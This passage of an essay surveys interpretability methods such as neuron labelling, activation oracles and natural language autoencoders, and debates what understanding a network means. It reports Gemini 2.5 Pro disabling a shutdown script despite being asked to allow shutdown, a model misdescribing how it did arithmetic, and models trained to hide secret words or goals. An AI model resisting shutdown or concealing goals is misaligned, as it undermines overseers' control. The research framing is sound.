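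If we want a person to grasp the network, we have at least one reason to prefer a simple key. Someone with a two-line algorithm and a key that is itself an eight-layer neural network can use the algorithm, but to tell what it has to do with the network she is studying, she would also need to understand the key. This reason concerns what people can understand, though, and isn't evidence about how networks store information. A network might depend on something that we could only describe with a very complicated key, and then we might be unable to grasp that dependence at all.

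Testing the key on new cases can also catch the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear key did very well on new sentences with familiar names, but badly on names absent from its own training data. Testing on new examples therefore isn't enough if they share features with the old ones that the key could have memorized.

### Dead fish and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the ones that would pass by chance.

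*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results for neural networks. In one experiment, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. They trained a *probe*, a separate program that reads information from the model's activations, to tell whether each sentence was positive or negative. The probe did better than guessing. The model had learned nothing about film reviews, but its activations still contained traces of the words. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, you might work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represented it.

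A simple precaution is to try the same method on networks with random weights. Suppose an algorithm matches a trained network on 95% of patches. We could make 99 copies of the network with random weights and search each one for a match. If three of the copies also reached 95%, four of the 100 networks would have done at least that well, and we could report a *p*-value of 0.04. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that all 99 copies might reach 95% if the key is complicated enough, in which case we would learn almost nothing from the match about what training had done.

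This is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Passing it suggests that a finding is related to what the network learned, but doesn't show which of two algorithms is right if both match the trained network and fail on the random ones. Another useful comparison is a partly trained network that can't yet do the task. If a method gives the same result on that network as on the finished one, the result can't explain how the finished network does the task.

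### What a patch can tell us

Some disputes about interpretability arise because researchers claim more than their experiments show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations in one layer, we know the layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations makes the model refuse more often, we also know the change has a causal effect on refusals, at least on the prompts we tried. But we don't know that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak.

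They also distinguish average effects from what would have happened on a particular prompt, and argue that claims of the second kind are usually hard to verify. We could easily find out what our network would have done on (1, 0) if h2 had been 1, by running it again with that change, because we were asking about a number in the network. But if we ask whether a model would have refused a request had it regarded the request as dangerous, we first have to decide which activations amount to regarding it as dangerous, and for that we need a key.

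Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they are considering, and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. They illustrate this last point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. For the split network, a careful researcher who had patched only h1 and h2, one at a time, would report that h2 might stand for "both" either alone or together with h3, and that she hadn't tried patching h3.

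This would prevent a lot of confusion, but it doesn't tell us which explanation to accept, and intervention data alone aren't enough to decide. The key should be too simple to do the task by itself, and researchers should limit its complexity before they look for a match. The algorithm should keep matching when the inputs change in ways the key couldn't have memorized, and when we patch several parts at once. The same search shouldn't succeed on random networks. If several explanations meet these conditions, we can reasonably choose the simplest, because it's the one a person is most likely to be able to use.

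More than one account may meet these requirements, but a person who learns one that does is much more likely to be able to answer what-if questions that nobody has asked yet. Suppose we copy h1 from (1, 1) into (0, 0) in our original network. Someone who has only the rule for the network's outputs can't predict what will happen. Someone who knows the algorithm with the two checks can predict that the answer will change from no to yes, and someone who can also do the arithmetic can predict that the output will be 2.

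## How far can explanations of a neural network in words be trusted?

Anyone can check the sentence "h2 stands for 'both inputs are 1'" against a table with four rows. A large language model has too many units for people to write and check such a sentence for each one, so researchers have used other language models to do it. These models will write a fluent description of any unit you show them, but fluency is weak evidence that the description is correct, because we have already seen that a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

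### Labelling a neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons, or units, of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large amount of text and picked out excerpts on which a given neuron was most active. They then gave GPT-4 the words of these excerpts, with the neuron's activation on each word, and had it write a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

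To score the label, they gave GPT-4 the label and some text without the activations, and asked it to predict the activation on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose GPT-4 labels a neuron "days of the week", and we test the label on four words (the numbers are made up):

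| Word | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 |
| Monday | 6 | 10 |
| castle | 0 | 0 |
| spoon | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is high, at 0.94, but it falls to 0.63 if we add "Thursday" and the neuron stays at 0 when GPT-4 predicts 10. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the test includes "Thursday".

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The summary also notes that a label describes only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron labelled "full stops" might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

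### Testing the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, noticed that the score came from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

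1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005.

So even though half of the label is wrong, the test will miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time.

To look for such mistakes directly, they took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words that the label covered and checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

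These labels did much better than labels paired with neurons at random, which had no success. But labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more successful. Among the 300, the correlation between these scores and success was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues also tested the labels by patching. If a neuron represents years, and we run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's value from "The year after 2000 is", the model should continue with 2001. They used similar tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, such as naming the capital of Canada. For each task, they patched the neurons whose labels best matched the concept, then patched the same number of random neurons for comparison. Choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Patching the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept worked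 far better in every task, so the labels had missed relevant neurons.

They never found a task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as its label implied. A label can fail this test and still correctly describe when its neuron activates. Suppose we split h2 in our small network into ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the effect. If we patch one copy from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the output falls only from 1 to 0.8, which still means yes. The label "both inputs are 1" is exactly right about when that copy activates. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the network relies on that copy alone.

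Some labels are too vague to be right or wrong. For example, it's unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of all labels contain "related to". We could ask a person what she meant by a description like this, but we can't do that with a label in a file. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

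### Making pictures to check a label

More recent methods build a check into the labelling. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) label neurons in networks that classify photographs. They find the photographs that most activate a neuron, group similar ones together, and use another model to choose phrases that describe each group. They then use an image generator to make new pictures from each phrase and test whether the neuron responds to them. A response counts only if it is stronger than the neuron's response to 99% of ordinary photographs.

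Based on the same set of photographs, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed like reasonable labels for one neuron. When it was tested on new pictures, beards activated it only 26% of the time, while curly coats did so 98% of the time.

In a standard image network, the labels that passed the check activated their neurons 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Ji and colleagues discard labels that do worse than average before calculating this figure, which raises it. Without the checking step, the figure was 73%, still higher than the best earlier method, but by about half as much.

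The check also covers only half of what Huang and colleagues tested. It shows that curly coats activate the neuron, but a neuron that responded equally well to curly coats, carpets and broccoli would also pass. Because the researchers change the picture and watch the neuron, they learn what the neuron depends on but not what it affects. In a separate experiment, they switched off a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and the network got worse mainly at recognising members of the cat family, which tells us much more about what that neuron is for.

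Labels based on the most activating pictures can also miss the features that suppress a neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) investigates neurons that are active partly because something is absent. A neuron that helps to identify Border Collies may respond to Border Collie features, while features of the Leonberger, another large furry dog, may suppress it. The pictures that activate it most contain no Leonbergers, so someone labelling the neuron from those pictures wouldn't think to mention Leonbergers.

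Hesse and colleagues tested how common this is. For each neuron in the last layers of several networks, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In one network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it suppressed the neuron.

An explanation of a network can be seriously misleading if it leaves out what the network infers from the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions, using photographs in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They trained a second network on the same photographs, but penalised it for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The second network recognised 88% of malignant lesions in photographs without patches, but only 17% when patches were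 added, because it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. "The network no longer treats a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign" might have been a fair description of the training's effect, but a doctor who relied on it would have been badly wrong about the malignant lesions with patches. When the training also penalised using the lack of a patch as evidence of cancer, the 17% rose to 43%.

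### Asking about activations

A label describes a neuron in general. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about the particular activations that another model computes for a particular text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model they want to study. The question goes in as ordinary text, preceded by some question marks that serve as placeholders. After the copy's second layer, they add the recorded activations to the activations at those placeholders:

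h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here *h* is the list of numbers already at the placeholder, *v* is the recorded list, and the double bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow in space. The formula rescales the recorded arrow to the length of the one already there and then adds the two, so the copy never receives activations of a wildly unusual size.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it identifies the instructions the original model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, it produces the words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

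Such training can teach an oracle a shortcut that researchers call *text inversion*. Activations recorded at the end of a passage about greyhounds contain traces of the passage. An oracle could use them to reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader of the text would, so its answers would give us no further information about the network.

Karvonen and colleagues guard against it by asking the oracle about things that aren't in the text. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In another, the model followed an instruction that it received in code and kept hidden. They also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name.

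| What the oracle had to find | Right answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model |
| Facts about invented people (openly available models) | about 14% | about 5% without the oracle training |

The oracles were often the best tool available, but they were still wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five. Claude Haiku 3.5 did better on the invented people, at 35%. Low scores on that test may be partly due to the models under study. They could answer more than 80% of open questions about these people but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have contained the facts in any robust form.

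Karvonen and colleagues admit that the oracle often guesses wrong and usually answers even when it has little evidence. Its wrong answers read just like its right ones. They also say that, unlike slower methods, an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer or offer a mechanism that researchers could test.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training, mainly by writing better questions. They took a model's written reasoning, cut it in two, and asked questions about the second part that would be hard to answer just from reading the first. The new oracles are less vague but still "hallucinate frequently", according to Bauer and colleagues. In many cases, a researcher could have learned as much by reading what the model wrote.

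They did find a simple way to tell which answers to trust. You ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep its answer only if at least eight agree. On a version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this rule. With it, the oracle gave a usable answer to only 19.4% of the questions, but 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, you would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and 806 with no usable answer, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. If I had to act on the answers, I would much rather use the rule, but a reader who only wants ideas to investigate might prefer to go without it.

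An oracle's answers can also leave out information that its own numbers contain. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, it was right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "No". But its numbers favoured "No" less strongly when the model was being sycophantic. Given one sycophantic case and one non-sycophantic case, comparing how strongly the numbers favoured "No" identified the sycophantic one 83% of the time.

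### Descriptions that have to be turned back into numbers

Somebody has to know the right answers to train an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two models. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

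1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and a description that is no help at all gives 0. Their systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward a description for being true. If the first model wrote "dogs" for every passage about bread, and the second learned that "dogs" meant bread, the two would do very well. To discourage private codes like this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of texts that Claude has written, and penalise the first model for drifting too far from ordinary language. The descriptions still contain plainly false claims. For instance, a text that mentions a dynasty may lead to a description that names a king the text doesn't mention.

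*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much reconstruction depends on the descriptions being true. It compares two systems trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's honest descriptions, and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the honest system explained 0.70 of the variance and the dishonest one 0.68, even though 99.3% of the dishonest system's claims were false or implausible as descriptions of the text. Training also reduced the honest system's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

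One likely reason is that nearly all the descriptions, including the false ones, correctly quote the last word of the text, which may be most of what the second model needs. The experiment used a small model and relatively little training data, and Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about the general theme are plausible, compared with 28% of those that name a person or thing and 24% of those that give a detail. A researcher can therefore reasonably use it to learn that a text relates to a dynasty, but shouldn't rely on its claims about the king.

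Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test descriptions by changing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse and cheese, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the second line then ended with a word that fitted the edit, most often "mouse" or "house".

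This is a real what-if question, and the description helped to answer it. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how the same change affects a model that isn't planning a rhyme, since adding something mouse-like to a model's activations may make it write about mice anyway. But earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same kind of planning by a different method, which gives independent reason to believe the description in this case.

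### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

That earlier work was Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. It also contains an example of a model giving a wrong account of itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. The researchers traced which patterns in its activations contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One computes the approximate size of the sum, around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

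When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school. You add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

This explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, but it is wrong about what happened inside the network. Watching the model do more sums wouldn't expose the mistake, because both methods give the right answers, so we need to consider a change inside the network. Suppose we left the rough estimate alone and replaced the last-digit path's activations with those from 31 + 52, whose last digits are 1 and 2. If the model used the school method, the units would add up to 3 with nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. If the two-path account is right, the model should combine the estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 3 and answer 93.

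The model presumably learned the school method from the many explanations of addition in its training data, and learned to do sums quickly by a separate process. Its account of how it adds is therefore much like the boy's account of the fire. If the model writes out the units, the carried 1 and the tens before giving its answer, the later words can depend on the earlier ones, and the school method may describe how it reached the answer. It is a mistake to assume that the method also describes what the model does when it answers at once.

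### Can a model's account of itself help us predict it?

For many purposes, predicting what a model will do matters more than knowing what happens inside it. In 2023, "Do Models Explain Themselves?", by Yanda Chen and colleagues, proposed a test of whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the original answer was right. Chen and colleagues use *counterfactual simulatability* to mean how well an explanation supports such predictions, and they measured how often the predictions were correct.

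"Do Models Explain Themselves?" found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led people to predict the model's answers to related questions incorrectly, and that the explanations people found most convincing weren't reliably the most accurate. Developers often train models on human approval, so if people approve of explanations that sound right, a model could get better at winning approval without becoming any easier to predict. Both models are now very old, so the result may not hold for today's models, but it suggests what to test in them.

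We could also train models to describe themselves correctly, using experiments to check their descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues discuss work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who train language models to explain parts of their own computation, including the effects of activation patching. The researchers already know what each patch did, so they can check the model's answers. A model trained this way explained its own computations better than a different model could. This suggests a model has some useful access to its own workings, though it may describe them badly without this training.

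Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, uses no explanations in words. His system interferes with parts of its own small network, records how performance changes, and learns to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. Its average error on new pairs of parts fell from 0.0335 after 4 experiments on pairs to 0.0148 after 56. In another experiment, he shuffled the records so that each intervention was matched with the result of a different one. The error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 with the correct records, so the system had learned the effects of particular interventions, not just what effects were typical.

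It learned which parts were redundant, meaning that one could do the work of another, but it did not reliably learn which parts needed to work together. When choosing a repair, it did no better overall than a simpler system that just remembered the results of past experiments. Within those limits, it can anticipate how changes to one part of itself would affect the whole, which is what Grimm means by grasping, but it has no way to explain this to anyone. Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain how it did its sum, but it lacked this kind of grasp.

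### What a sentence has to get right

Our original small network shows how much a sentence can leave out. Suppose a language model is given only the input that most activates h2, which is (1, 1), and writes "h2 detects that the inputs are the same". This description is right about (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the inputs differ and h2 is 0, but wrong about (0, 0), where the inputs are the same and h2 is still 0. "h2 is active when both inputs are 1" is right about all four inputs, but someone who knows only this can't say what would happen if we patched h2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0). Someone who also knows that h2 turns a yes into a no when it is active can predict that the output would change from yes to no.

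A sentence about a large network should meet the same standard before we count it as evidence that anyone understands the network. It has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong, and it has to hold up on inputs that weren't used to write it. If it describes a neuron, those inputs should include some that ought to leave the neuron inactive or suppress it. The sentence also has to predict what will change if we intervene on the part it describes, and predict this better than a sentence about another part would. If it comes from an oracle, it should contain information we couldn't have worked out by reading the text ourselves. Most of the labels and descriptions in use have passed only some of these tests, and it would help if researchers said which.

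Even an explanation that passes all these tests may give its reader little understanding. A researcher who believes a well-tested oracle's answer that a model's secret word is "moon" is like the friend who heard about the coffee over the phone. To check whether she understands more than that, she can predict what the model would do if the relevant activations were changed, then change them and run it.

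## What should interpretability research aim to produce?

People who study neural networks disagree about whether they should aim to predict the effects of a change. Some would rather have explanations that other people can read and use, and some only want to fix particular problems. Others think we would learn more by studying how networks are trained.

### The explanation inside the network

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies what goes on inside a network, as translating the network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to think this is possible. They argue that when a network has learned to handle new cases, its internal steps already amount to an implicit explanation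 of what it does. They think researchers should extract that explanation and put it in a shorter form that gives other people "understanding which generalises".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Getting the outputs right isn't enough. Our two small networks gave the same answers, but a faithful explanation of one would give the wrong intermediate values for the other. A copy of all the weights would be perfectly faithful, so faithfulness can't be the only aim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the explanation to be compressed in a way that helps people, unlike a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

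A network may not have an explanation that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that it does the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and they say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. The principle could be true of some of a network's abilities and false of others.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that researchers should look for mechanisms, but deny that there must be one correct way to divide a network into parts. They give the example of the *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. If researchers make the list longer, a feature often splits, as when a feature for punctuation becomes one for commas and another for full stops. This looks like a failure to people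 who expect a single true list. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study both cells and ecosystems without asking which is the right level. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that the explanation inside a network is unique. I think both sides are partly right. "Punctuation" and "commas" can both be good descriptions, because one is just more detailed than the other. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions two teams that studied the same model and proposed mechanisms that couldn't both be right. Different purposes don't justify such a contradiction. If the two accounts really conflict, they should predict different results for some patch, which researchers should test.

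### Judging research by what it achieves

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on *proxy tasks*. A proxy task has a clear result and can be tried on today's models, and success on it would make researchers more confident about the real goal.

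The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They made the autoencoders better at reconstructing activations, but didn't know how good a reconstruction had to be to be useful. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, the model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.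 The researchers had guessed what the behaviour depended on, changed that one thing, and got the result they expected. By Grimm's test, they had grasped something about the model without looking inside it.

This approach can still aim for understanding. The team points out that proxy tasks can test understanding directly. In one such task, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise treat practical usefulness as a kind of *fruitfulness*, which they define as how probable an explanation makes data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. Someone who has memorised every past result from the sugar factory can account for all of them, but her list isn't fruitful.

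*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers must always beat simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever passed that test, not whatever produced understanding. This danger is real if the tasks only reward getting a model to behave, but smaller if they reward correct predictions about what will happen after a change. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do because they enjoy it.

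### Understanding how networks learn

In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network and train it to recognise objects. A person can understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about cats, chairs and everything else in its photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could understand those nearly as easily. They suggested that neuroscientists might also do better to study how brains develop and learn. (Kording is also the neuroscientist who helped to remove transistors from the Donkey Kong chip.)

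In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would mostly predict overall quantities, such as how a network's performance depends on the amount of training data. They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other, and compare the first to physics and the second to biology.

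Suppose a network gets 20% of its answers wrong, and each doubling of its training data reduces the errors by a tenth. Someone who knows this can work out that four times as much data would bring the errors down to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2%, but not which questions the network would still get wrong. A researcher who has studied one circuit closely may know why the network gets a particular question wrong without knowing how it would do with more data. These two people can answer what-if questions about different changes. We would still need research on trained networks even if we had a theory of learning, because a doctor who wants to know how a model would respond if a patient's blood pressure were higher won't find out from the training code.

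### Settling for part of the explanation

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, thinks we can have only partial interpretations of a neural network, not a complete explanation. He recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the empire it shows, and later generations find it useless.

Some philosophers argue that a partial or inaccurate account can give people understanding. In "The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Andrés Páez suggests that we can understand a complicated model by using a simpler one that approximates it. The simpler model is false, but Will Fleisher argues in "Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI" (2022) that scientists have always learned from models they know to be false. Dellsén's definition also allows inaccurate models to provide understanding.

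Emily Sullivan's "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) is about using a network to understand the world. She argues that this depends less on how much we know about the network's insides than on how much evidence connects the patterns it finds to the thing we want to understand. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding of skin cancer. We have much less reason to think that faces reveal people's sexual orientation, so we would learn little about it from a network that classifies photographs of faces by orientation.

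### Can people predict the model?

If simplified explanations help people understand a model, they should also help people predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates and two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

In half of the experiment, students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. In the other half, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The network was wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews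 correctly.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. One of them, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained, which is a small-scale version of what Páez has in mind. The network classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave high weights to "funny" and "moment" and a small negative weight to "sucks". The altered review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". A student who used the weights would correctly predict that the network would still classify it as positive.

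The explanations were much less helpful when the network classified "a bittersweet film" as positive and "a teary film" as negative (a few other words had changed too). A method called Anchor identified "bittersweet" as enough for the positive answer, but students couldn't learn from this what would happen without the word. LIME gave tiny weights to every word it listed, so students had no reason to expect that changing them would matter. After seeing an explanation, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

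Only two results showed a clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar example and the features that mattered to the comparison raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points, from about 63%. The margin of error was around 9 points for both. The paper reports 20 overlapping comparisons, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance. The students had also seen the examples once before, which might have helped them a little even without the explanations. The study was too small to rule out benefits from the other methods, but it gives no reason to assume them.

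The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. This is a problem for Demichelis, who says that the only possible evidence that a person has understood something is her own sense of having understood it. The students' ratings may have reflected the same illusion of explanatory depth that people have about zips.

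By the time of the test, some students had trouble remembering what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduced this problem by alternating between training and testing. It also asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a model less confident in its answer. When the model was a neural network, popular explanations of individual answers didn't make people better at this, but showing them which words mattered to a much simpler model trained to imitate the network did. Páez and Fleisher could reasonably take this as support, since people learned to control the network by studying something that only roughly resembled it.

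### What the grandmasters learned

Those people had highlighted words or weights to learn from, whereas the chess players in another experiment had only moves. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people don't have.

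When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the chosen plan with plans it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that would make the weighted total of AlphaZero's activations higher at each step of the chosen plan than at the same step of a rejected one. They call such a set of weights a concept. Suppose three activations are 2, 5 and 1 at one step of the chosen plan, and 2, 3 and 4 at the same step of a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3, so the second activation is enough to tell the plans apart at that step. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program learn to play similar positions, and if it seemed to contain something missing from grandmasters' games.

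In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this concept is roughly about manoeuvres across the whole board, but that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

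So they taught by example. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some positions, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. They each saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three stages. The preliminary version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives these scores:

| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
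|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth. If that is right, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how much they learned about particular concepts. They might just have noticed that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong in this experiment. It would help to compare them with other grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions.

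If the result holds up, someone can pass on a grasp of what matters in a position without stating an explanation, at least to people who already know a lot about chess. The grandmasters may still have ended up with an explanation. Their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, and they may well have put the ideas into words for themselves. They learned from AlphaZero's moves as people learn about Mars from Lipton's orrery.

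Their understanding was also of chess, not of AlphaZero. A grandmaster may see why the queen should go to c1 without knowing which activations would have to change for the program to capture on h5. In Sullivan's terms, the grandmaster has learned about the game from the network.

### What do we need the understanding for?

An engineer who repairs a fault needs to know what the fault depends on, but she doesn't have to explain it to anyone. The researchers who clarified Gemini's instructions could have fixed the problem without writing about it. Sometimes she doesn't even need to know much about the fault, because she can try different repairs until one works. That is fine if she can test the repair in all the conditions that matter. If she can't, she needs to know why it worked, or the repair may be only partial. After one such repair to a skin-cancer network, a coloured patch no longer made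 it more likely to classify a lesion as benign, but a missing patch still made it more likely to classify one as cancer.

Predicting how a model will behave in new conditions requires grasping the dependencies those conditions affect. A record of past behaviour is enough only while nothing important changes, as the example of the forecaster with the barometer shows. Being able to explain those dependencies helps in teaching other people, but prediction doesn't require it. A grandmaster could reliably predict AlphaZero's next move without being able to explain how she does it.

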